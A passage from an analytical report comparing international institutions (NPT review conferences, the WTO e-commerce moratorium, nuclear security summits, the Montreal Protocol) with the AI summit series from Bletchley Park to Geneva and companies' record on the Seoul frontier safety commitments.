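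The review conferences offer another way to check.

| Conference | Agreed final document? | Main dispute when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | yes | |
| 1980 | no | disarmament and a test ban |
| 1985 | yes | |
| 1990 | no | a test ban |
| 1995 | extension agreed, but no review of the treaty | disarmament |
| 2000 | yes | |
| 2005 | no | the agenda, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | yes | |
| 2015 | no | a conference on the Middle East |
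| 2022 | no | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | no | Iran |

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) agreed at two of the four review conferences before its permanent extension in 1995 and at two of the six since. The first four conferences after the extension alternated between success and failure, as the four before it had. The run of three failures began only in 2015, so the extension is at most part of the explanation for them. In 1980 and 1990, non-nuclear states refused to endorse a text because the nuclear powers had done too little. But in 2015 and 2022 a nuclear power refused, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. This shift would be expected if the nuclear powers no longer needed anything from the conferences, though wars and quarrels among the large powers would have had a similar effect.

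The 2026 conference met in New York for four weeks and closed on 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, presented a draft very early, and Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* credits that draft with bringing the parties remarkably close to agreement. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) calls the text "very modest", since it would mainly have reaffirmed the treaty and earlier conferences' decisions. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on a passage faulting Iran. Iran refused it, and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament.

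Non-nuclear states have looked for leverage elsewhere. In 2017, 122 of them adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, much as other governments had done with landmines. No nuclear-armed country has joined it.

### The moratorium that two governments let lapse

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. They made the promise temporary and usually renewed it at their ministerial conferences, about every two years. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes the work programme that was supposed to examine the subject between renewals. After 28 years, members still had not agreed whether the promise covered only the data or also the film or program that the data carried. The recurring deadline had led them to renew the promise without the review that was meant to inform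 their decision.

Members let the moratorium lapse twice, when the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed over other issues, and later restored it. Renewal became contentious as digital trade grew and several developing countries worried about lost revenue. Until the last days of the 2022 conference, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal. Elms (2026) writes in *The WTO Limps Out of MC14* that some members had come to see renewal as a useful "hostage" in other negotiations. In 2022 ministers added an explicit expiry date for the first time, and in 2024 they set the moratorium to end at the next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

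That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026. Hardly anyone there was asking for the moratorium to end, but it expired because the members could not agree on how long to extend it. India and South Africa had stopped insisting on expiry, and the United States had given up its demand for a permanent ban and proposed an extension to the end of 2030. Brazil wanted the usual two years. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members favoured the longer extension and two, Brazil and Turkey, opposed it.

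Both sides were bargaining. USTR says the United States disliked a separate moratorium on certain complaints about intellectual property but agreed to extend it for the same length of time as part of a compromise package. According to participants who spoke to the Third World Network, Brazil complained that one delegation would discuss nothing else until it had an extension of more than four years.

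Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. But Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without a decision, and by July the council's chair was planning to restart consultations after the summer. Twenty-three members have promised one another not to charge the duties, starting on 8 May. A larger group of 66 or 67 is bringing a separate agreement on electronic commerce into force, which includes a ban on the duties that its members expect to be permanent.

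The lapse has probably done little immediate damage. Elms points out that customs offices have no practical way to collect the duties, and the WTO could never enforce the promise through its dispute procedure. The lapse also showed which members cared enough about the rule to rebuild it, but they are only part of the membership. EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026) calls a moratorium among all members the only lasting solution.

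### After the last nuclear security summit

The leaders who ended the nuclear security summits in 2016 tried to pass their work to other bodies. They adopted action plans for the IAEA, the United Nations, Interpol, the Global Partnership (a group of donors that helps countries secure dangerous weapons and materials) and the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which Russia and the United States chaired together. They also created a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials who would meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference. Any government could attend, even if it had not been at the summits.

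Bunn, Roth and Tobey (2019), in *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, found that the plans had "led to little action". Most endorsed work the bodies were already doing. The UN plan did lead to a meeting in December 2017 on the treaty against nuclear terrorism. But participants had also promised more money for a UN disarmament fund and for Interpol, and Bunn and colleagues found little sign of either. In 2016 the FBI cut its funding for Interpol's nuclear work. The IAEA's spending on nuclear security fell from €38 million to €28 million within two years of the summit.

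The IAEA was supposed to take the lead, but many of its member governments had not been invited to the summits. Some of them opposed anything that came out of the summits, and some saw nuclear security as a distraction from disarmament. The ministerial declaration from the IAEA's December 2016 conference mentioned neither the summits nor the Contact Group. By 2020 the Contact Group was looking for new leadership, and it went dormant during the pandemic. India never held the summit on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction that it had promised for 2018.

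The IAEA's ministerial conferences on nuclear security drew 34 ministers in 2013, 47 in 2016 and a record 53 in 2020, even as governments made fewer commitments, according to Roth (2024) in *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*. In Vienna in May 2024, the ministers failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. Diplomats told Roth that Iran had objected to language on gender diversity and that every other government was ready to accept the text. The failure reflects the difficulty of reaching consensus more than the end of the Nuclear Security Summits. Australia and Kazakhstan, which presided, issued their own statement instead. More than 70 countries supported it, and Roth thinks it was more ambitious than a consensus text could have been.

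The clearest decline is in removals. Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, counts 15 countries that got rid of their civilian weapons-usable material in the summit years and only two since 2016. The easiest removals came first, which explains some of the difference. Cann and colleagues used a count of 32 countries with such material in 2010 and 24 at the end of 2015, and Holgate puts the number at 22 now. Nine of these have nuclear weapons and will not give up their stocks. About 8 of the other 23 removed their material in six years, and 2 of the remaining 15 did so in the next ten. The number of candidates fell by only a third, which is too little to explain such a large drop. The difficulty of the remaining cases may explain more of it, since Malin and Roth had already identified political obstacles in Belarus and South Africa, which held hundreds of kilograms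 of highly enriched uranium.

Russia's withdrawal also came before the summits ended. It suspended nearly all nuclear security cooperation with the United States after the 2014 Crimea crisis, stayed away from the last summit, and then opposed IAEA support for the summits' initiatives. American spending on nuclear security had been falling for years under Obama. Roth thinks political attention peaked several years before 2016.

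The pandemic halted the IAEA's expert reviews of national security arrangements, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 deepened the divisions within the agency. Both made the decline worse, but neither can have started it, because Bunn and colleagues were already describing it in January 2019.

Ending the summits probably did some harm, though nobody has measured how much, because no later meeting gave officials a deadline for producing something their leader could announce. If the summits had continued, Russia would probably still have stayed away, and Obama's successor might not have attracted other leaders as he did. Malin and Roth had suggested a leaders' session alongside the G20 every four years, but no G20 host took up the idea.

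Much of the summits' work survived. Countries that shipped out their uranium have not got it back, and Holgate considers many of the other pledges irreversible too. About two dozen national training centres opened, mostly in the summit years. A few of the joint pledges still have active sponsors. Belgium and the United States lead work on insider threats, Britain on transport, and Norway on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium. More than 50 countries sent people to a 2024 symposium on insider threats.

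The amended convention on protecting nuclear material has lasted best. Its rules required one review conference five years after the amendment took effect in 2016, and further conferences only if a majority of the parties asked for them. The first opened in March 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, and the parties still agreed by consensus on a substantive outcome. A majority then asked the IAEA to convene another, which is due in 2027. Neakrase suggests that each conference could set the date of the next. That would keep the series from lapsing, but the parties would no longer have to show that they still wanted it.

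## Technical bodies and permanent staff between meetings: the Montreal Protocol

Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, have met every year since 1989 and still make decisions that change what factories produce. Expert panels, a fund and a small permanent secretariat do much of the work between meetings. The leaders who ended the nuclear security summits left nothing comparable in place.

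The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. In 1985, governments agreed on a convention that required research but no cuts. Two years later, under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and developing countries got ten extra years. The protocol now has 198 parties, and the Ozone Secretariat says they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

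### What happens between meetings

Three panels advise the parties on ozone science, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and costs. They publish full assessments at least every four years. The technology panel also reports every year on substitutes and answers questions from the parties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) reports that this panel has 19 members and more than 150 volunteer experts, who work in five committees on subjects such as refrigeration and foams. The panel's members meet online at least once a month and in person three times a year.

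According to the *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, governments receive this advice unedited. In the climate regime, by contrast, governments approve the summaries of scientific reports line by line.

A working group of all the parties meets each summer to narrow disagreements, and the conference makes decisions in the autumn. Some decisions cannot wait, because the fund's budget runs out every three years and exemptions from the bans expire. If delegates fail to agree, projects lose funding or users lose access to a chemical.

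The parties can change the rules in two ways.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | faster or deeper cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers | adding a new chemical or a new kind of rule |
| Decision | consensus, or as a last resort a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries | consensus, or as a last resort a two-thirds vote |
| Who has to comply | every party | only parties that ratify |
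| Example from the 1990 London conference | in force after about eight months | in force after about two years |

Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol* bases adjustments on the panels' assessments and requires six months' notice of any proposal. Originally, the governments voting for an adjustment also had to represent at least half of total consumption, which gave the largest users a collective veto. The London Amendment replaced this requirement with the double majority. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the parties, so they could reach two-thirds alone, but they cannot impose cuts on rich countries unless a majority of rich countries agree.

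The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never held a vote. In July 2026, when two Eastern European nominees competed for one committee seat, the secretariat warned that a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the treaty's history. The regional group then settled on Azerbaijan. An unused voting rule can still matter, because a government that expects to lose a vote gains little by holding out. Indonesia was in that position at the 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Saudi Arabia is not at the climate conferences, where the parties never adopted a voting rule.

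### Bringing forward the end of HCFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do less harm to the ozone layer, so the parties accepted them as a stopgap. Developing countries could increase their use until 2015, had to hold it at that level from 2016, and would have to stop in 2040. These rules encouraged growth, since a country that used more in 2015 would have a higher limit afterwards.

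Several governments, including Argentina, Brazil and the United States, proposed earlier dates. The chairs of the talks combined the proposals into one list of issues, which delegates discussed informally in Montreal on 28 July 2007. When the conference opened there in September, China pointed to a lack of alternative technologies and the effect on its workforce, and Colombia asked for money from the fund, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The parties adopted the new schedule on the last evening and asked experts to work out its cost before the parties set the next budget.

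| Rule for developing countries | Before 2007 | After 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference level | use in 2015 | average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Cuts along the way | none | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 |
| End date | 2040 | 2030, then an average of 2.5% a year for repairing old equipment until 2040 |

Suppose a country used 100 tonnes a year in 2009 and 2010 and was on course to double that by 2015. Under the old rules, it could have used 200 tonnes a year until 2040. Under the new rules, it had to cut its use to 90 tonnes in 2015 and 32.5 tonnes in 2025.

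The new dates took effect for every party in May 2008, without any new ratification. Later that year, the parties approved $490 million for the fund for 2009 to 2011, only slightly more than the $470 million for the previous three years.

An industry group, the EFCTC, noted that the decision would hardly affect the European Union, which had already planned to ban the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from 2010. Its main effect was in developing countries, where use was growing fast and governments had no earlier limit to meet. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* estimates that the decision could prevent emissions equivalent to 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2040. The actual reduction depended on what replaced the HCFCs, and many manufacturers chose hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse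 gases.

### Money, trade and measurement

The Multilateral Fund pays a developing country's agreed extra cost of complying with the protocol. If a refrigerator factory needs a new production line for $10 million, and would have spent $8 million replacing the old line anyway, the fund pays $2 million. China and India joined the protocol only after the parties created the fund in 1990. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

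The treaty also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. Suppose a country would save 4 units by staying out, but would lose 1 unit for every tenth of the world market that members control. When members have 30 per cent of the market, the country does better outside. At 50 per cent it does better by joining, and its membership increases the loss for countries that stay out. The same pressure keeps governments coming to unproductive meetings, but the ozone parties used it to bring countries into a treaty with demanding rules.

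The parties can also restrict a member's trade. In November 2025, they suspended all HCFC trade with North Korea, which had repeatedly exceeded its limits, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). They had never imposed this penalty before. It probably has little effect on North Korea, since sanctions already block most of its trade, and the parties have not had to use it against a large economy.

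By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their figures for 2024, whereas only a little over half of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention file their forms. Scientists can also check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

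Air measurements do not always lead to action. Scientists have found more HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFCs, than governments' reports can explain. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily, but did not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

### The Kigali Amendment and its budget

In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs as well. Developed countries began in 2019 and must cut 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries began in 2024 and must cut 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group, including India, starts in 2028.

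HFCs were new to the treaty, so adding them took an amendment. The amendment came into force in 2019, but 22 parties had still not ratified it ten years after the Kigali conference, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). An adjustment would have applied to all 22 without ratification.

The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. It estimates that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. This assumes that HFC emissions would almost triple by 2050 without the amendment, so the benefit would be smaller if governments would have restricted HFCs anyway.

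The money has become harder to find.

| Budget period | Estimated need | Agreed budget | Of which carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | | $540 million | |
| 2024–2026 | | $965 million | about half |
| 2027–2029 | $1,230 million to $1,692 million | $695 million | $335 million |

The technology panel made the estimate, allAfrica reported during the talks in Kigali in November 2026. The agreed budget covers between 41 and 57 per cent of that estimate. Many delegates said this fell short of what developing countries need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

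In July, two donors, Australia and the United States, reasonably replied that the previous budget had far exceeded what recipients could use, and the $335 million carried over supports them. The panel had calculated costs from each country's reference level rather than its actual use. It had also assumed that every developing country would ratify, which it admitted was optimistic. But money can also go unspent because projects start slowly, and the cuts due in the next few years are larger. If countries start missing targets for lack of approved projects, that would show the budget was too small.

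### Does the credit belong to the institution or the problem?

The law professor Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor credit the institution. In *Fixing the Climate*, they describe the protocol as a product of experimentalism, in which people try out new technologies, find out quickly what works and spread the results. According to an article on PlenaMata, a Brazilian environmental website, firms test ways to meet a broad goal and report to committees of other firms, regulators and independent researchers. The technology panel then uses the committees' findings to revise the goals and write more specific rules for the next round.

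This matters because governments usually rely on companies to tell them what those companies can do. A manufacturer that says no substitute exists is harder to believe when competitors on the same committee have found one. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* adds that firms worked hard on substitutes because they believed the chemicals would actually be phased out. Exemptions for essential uses with no alternative had time limits, and an impartial technical body reviewed them.

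Sceptics point out how favourable the problem was. A small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply and could expect to sell the replacements at a higher price. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, the country would have gained about $1.4 trillion. Downs and colleagues would say the United States had reason to make much of the cut in CFCs anyway. Helping developing countries also took little money. Rich countries have promised them at least $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035, more than a thousand times the annual amount in the new ozone budget.

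*Ozone and climate governance* (2018) challenges the usual lesson on different grounds. It calls two assumptions held by admirers of the ozone treaty theoretically problematic and empirically questionable: that science drives policy, and that policymakers need a single international assessment to represent the science.

One way to separate the two explanations is to compare chemicals under the same treaty.

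| Chemical | Main users | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | makers of refrigerators, foams and sprays | available within a few years | developed countries stopped in 1996, developing ones in 2010 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | farmers and food stores | often dearer or less effective | developed countries' 2005 deadline, then about a decade of exemptions |
| HFCs | makers of cooling equipment | available for many uses | use has fallen since 2023 |
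| Nitrous oxide | released mostly from farm soils | none for most fertiliser use | no controls |

Methyl bromide shows how an exemption can weaken a deadline. The United States received exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of what it used in 1991. Gareau (2010) links this to weak economic incentives to give up the pesticide, and finds that industry dominated the outside groups taking part, especially when the science was uncertain. The exemptions shrank year by year, and the United States received its last for 2016.

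The parties have hardly begun to address nitrous oxide. In July 2026 Lesotho asked for a scientific and technical assessment of it, but withdrew the request because the African countries needed to consult further among themselves. Bahrain and others objected that many economies depend on farming. Switzerland, the EU, Britain and South Africa welcomed future discussions, but the parties closed the subject for the time being.

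HFCs provide the best evidence that the ozone system makes a difference. The Kyoto Protocol had covered them since 1997, yet when the Kigali conference met, world consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. Consumption peaked seven years later, after the parties to the Montreal Protocol had extended its production limits and its fund to HFCs. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2016 some companies had newer refrigerants to sell and supported the amendment, and the EU was already cutting its own use. The ozone system probably still made governments act sooner and together on chemicals they were willing to restrict, but there is little sign that it can make them address a chemical they would rather avoid.

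### Do good staff keep an organisation alive?

The Ozone Secretariat has a budget of about $5.9 million for 2026. Its staff prepare documents, collect data and circulate proposals, while the volunteer panels provide most of the technical judgement. Gray studied whether staff like these help explain which organisations stay alive.

She expected an organisation to do better if it could attract good staff and they could act without government interference. Nobody has ratings of staff quality for dozens of secretariats, so she used the extra pay that the US State Department offers its diplomats in difficult cities. In 2007 it offered none for Gaborone, home of the Southern African Development Community; 20 per cent for Lusaka, where a trade body with many of the same members is based; and 50 per cent for Freetown. The secretariats don't pay these allowances, so the figure only measures how unattractive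 the city is.

She measured independence on another scholar's scale, which runs from 0 (no joint institutions) to 5 (institutions that make the main decisions). The scale is based on what staff can do in practice, not what the treaty says. She then estimated how each factor was associated with an organisation being alive, a "zombie" or dead, allowing for members' wealth, conflicts between them, how similarly they voted at the UN, and the number of rival organisations. The table gives the results when she tested each condition separately.

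| | Alive | Zombie | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| More independent staff | more likely | no clear difference | less likely |
| Less attractive city | less likely | more likely | no clear difference |

The results stayed much the same when she replaced the pay figures with a city's flight connections.

Cause could also run the other way, since governments that expect little from an organisation may put it in an unattractive city and give its staff no power. Gray replies that governments would hardly bother to found an organisation they expected to fail. She also points to the Caribbean Community, whose founders could not have planned the later staffing problems at its headquarters in Guyana. Guyana was among the world's richer countries in 1960, but it later became one of the poorest in the Americas, and violent crime in the capital rose. A 2012 review found that the secretariat struggled to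 fill senior posts and that young staff left once they had improved their CVs.

That is a good answer on location but a weaker one on independence. Governments may give staff more freedom because an organisation is already doing well, and a measure of freedom in practice would reflect that. Gray's tests do not isolate cases in which staff gained powers, as the Andean Community's did in 1993, so they do not show whether organisations revive after such changes. Crime and instability in a city may also hold back regional trade directly, and she uses trade to judge whether an organisation is alive.

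The ozone treaty fits only part of her account. Its secretariat has little power of its own and is in Nairobi, which the State Department also counts as a hardship post. The panels are the independent bodies. Governments approve their members but do not edit their advice.

### Staff and rotating hosts

Every organisation in Gray's sample had a secretariat, so her figures cannot show that having one is better than having none. The comparison with informal summits therefore has to rest on individual cases.

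A rotating presidency lets each host stop the meetings, as Libya did with the Arab Maghreb Union. Algeria tried to restart them in 2001, but the attempt collapsed when Morocco's foreign minister stayed away. In the G20, a host can also drop the previous host from the troika, as the United States did this year. A secretariat can at least keep the records and send invitations, although it cannot make ministers come.

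Summits can borrow permanent staff, as the G20 does from the OECD. The Financial Stability Board has its own small staff in Basel and has outlasted many of the G20 hosts' themes. The AI summits have their own scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report.

Permanent bodies also need funding, and the Ozone Secretariat expects its cash to fall below the required reserve by 2031, partly because some governments do not pay their dues. Holding the conference every two years would save $1.5 million to $1.7 million a year, but many delegates were sceptical. For now the parties have agreed to smaller savings, including a trial of a shorter working-group meeting in 2027 and the use of software to translate documents. Many of the panels' experts have served unpaid for well over a decade, and the technology panel finds it hard to keep people for long.

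An assessment every four years suits the parties to the Montreal Protocol because they keep returning to the same chemicals. It would be much less useful to a summit whose host picks new priorities each year, unless the members agreed to keep a few subjects fixed for longer than one presidency.

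## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

Like the G20, the AI summits move from host to host, and each host picks the theme. The series has no charter, secretariat or fixed membership. Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit, and the next three were the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

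Britain hosted 27 other countries and the EU for two days at Bletchley Park. The meeting was small and closed to the public, and dealt mainly with *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. All the governments present, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that such systems could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to work together to understand the risks.

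They also backed a report on the state of scientific knowledge, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some of the governments agreed with leading companies that public institutes should test new models before release. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) credits the summit with prompting Britain, the United States, Singapore and the EU to set up AI safety institutes. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The tests were voluntary, so a company could still choose what to hand over.

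South Korea and France had agreed at Bletchley to host the next two meetings, which turned a single summit into a series.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video. Ten countries and the EU, but not China or India, adopted the Seoul Declaration, calling for more safety institutes and a network to connect them. The network began work that November.

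Ministers met in person the next day. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. China took part but did not sign. The ministers wanted proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The statements that governments issued in Paris and New Delhi contained no thresholds.

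The most demanding promises in Seoul came from companies. The UK government announced that 16 of them, including firms from the United States, China and the Middle East, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. Its statement dealt mainly with sustainability, human rights and inclusion, and 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed it.

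China signed, but the United States and Britain did not, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that worrying about safety and regulating too much would hold the technology back. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

The promises were mostly about money. Governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, mostly in data centres.

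Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test models, with more emphasis on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India held a much larger event from 16 to 21 February 2026. Delegations came from more than 100 countries, and 22 of them included a head of state or government. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts total attendance at 300,000, while Singh and colleagues put it at about 600,000. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said open admission was meant to democratise the summit.

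Governments kept joining the New Delhi Declaration after the meeting. It had 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 on 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and 92 by 12 March. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) includes 90 countries, among them the United States, Britain, China and Russia, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

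The declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI. Its seven themes include skills, energy use, science and access to computing power. The words "safety" and "frontier" do not appear. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and six times the signatories merely "take note" of a charter, platform or guide prepared for the summit. A working group had earlier proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. The declaration recognises a "Trusted AI Commons", which seems to be much the same thing.

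Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, signed a separate set of voluntary commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that India's technology minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The two largest pledges, from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, total $210 billion, but one runs for seven years and the other until 2035, so much of the money would arrive long after the minister's two years.

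It is too early to judge most of the follow-up. One of the main products was the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of successful AI projects that other countries could copy. Singh and colleagues work at Carnegie India, which helped create the collection, and they warn that it will become an unreliable archive unless somebody pays permanent staff to check and update the entries.

### Geneva, June 2027

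The Swiss government has set the fifth summit for 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as AI as a source of prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is therefore back on the agenda, though only alongside other aims. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, will coordinate the preparations. Planning for preliminary events began well ahead of the summit, and governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can all take part.

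The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, a little more than the Ozone Secretariat's annual budget. The council hopes for partnerships and joint approaches that outlast the summit, but it has not yet said what governments or companies should promise.

Swiss politicians disagree about how ambitious to be. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, favours international governance of AI only if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, argues in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026) that Geneva has to produce more than a group photo. He wants independent testing, because companies still largely check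 their own models, and an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks. Members of every party group signed a motion calling for more ambition and money. Andrey writes that the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament adopt it.

Swissinfo (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. Naming hosts two years ahead makes the series less likely to lapse for lack of a host. It also means governments arranged the sixth meeting before anyone could know whether the fifth would be useful.

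### What the texts have in common

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the main text | 28 countries, EU | 10 countries, EU | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency |
| United States | yes | yes | no | yes |
| China | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Mentions of "AI safety", by Singh and colleagues' count | 15 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
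| Main promise by companies | testing before release | safety frameworks and risk thresholds | none jointly on severe risks | usage data and multilingual tests |
| Months since the last summit | | 7 | 9 | 12 |

The four texts share little beyond support for international cooperation and for wider benefits from AI. The number of signatories has risen as mentions of safety have fallen, except that fewer signed at Seoul, which had a small leaders' session. Word counts are a crude measure, since a text can mention safety fifteen times without committing anyone to anything, but here they match the content. Governments made no new promises about severe risks in Paris or New Delhi.

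The change is clearer in what companies signed. In Seoul, a company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, from development to use;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so;
- publish a framework covering these points before the Paris summit.

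The New Delhi signatories agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can see the effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to strengthen tests in different languages and cultural settings. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this a retreat from the Seoul commitments, because nothing in the New Delhi agreement could stop a company from releasing a model.

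The New Delhi promises matter. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) explain that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one standard test, and that developers often just translate English tests. A translated medical test might contain little about tuberculosis, which is common in India and rare in much of the West, so a model could pass and still give Indian patients bad advice. Bhatia and colleagues also worry that companies will treat the promise as a formality, since no independent body has to check the tests.

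Downs and colleagues' question about what states would have done anyway also applies to companies. Anthropic had been publishing data on how people use its models since February 2025, and OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use that September. For these two, the usage promise mostly described what they already did. It may have changed what some of the other eleven companies did.

### Did companies keep the Seoul promises?

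The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one. All twelve were among the 20 that signed in Seoul or afterwards, but none of the three Chinese signatories was on the list. After the New Delhi summit, IAPS noted that several signatories had still not published a framework, a year after the deadline.

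Twelve of the 20 companies, or 60 per cent, therefore kept this promise. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, so at most nine companies, or 45 per cent, did something new. The summit deadline probably helped prompt some of those nine. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. The nuclear security summits also prompted officials to act, and the Belém conference prompted countries to submit late climate plans.

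Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers the companies that would have been easiest to embarrass, so future counts of published frameworks will be weaker evidence of the summits' influence. The Seoul summit may deserve some credit for the law, since legislators could build on a practice that most leading companies had already accepted.

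It is easier for companies to publish a safety framework than to follow it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March but did not publish its safety results until weeks later. The company replied that it was meeting its commitments. IAPS finds that companies have an uneven record on transparency and outside testing.

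The promise not to release a dangerous model is harder still to assess. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, so it can keep its promise by raising the thresholds. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to halt training whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and replaced it with one that depends partly on how far ahead its competitors are. Both companies can reasonably argue that a careful company that stops alone may only give the lead to a careless one. But this is the same prisoners' dilemma that governments face in the model of attendance, and the Seoul commitments were supposed to help companies escape it by having them all promise at once.

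### The White House commitments, scored

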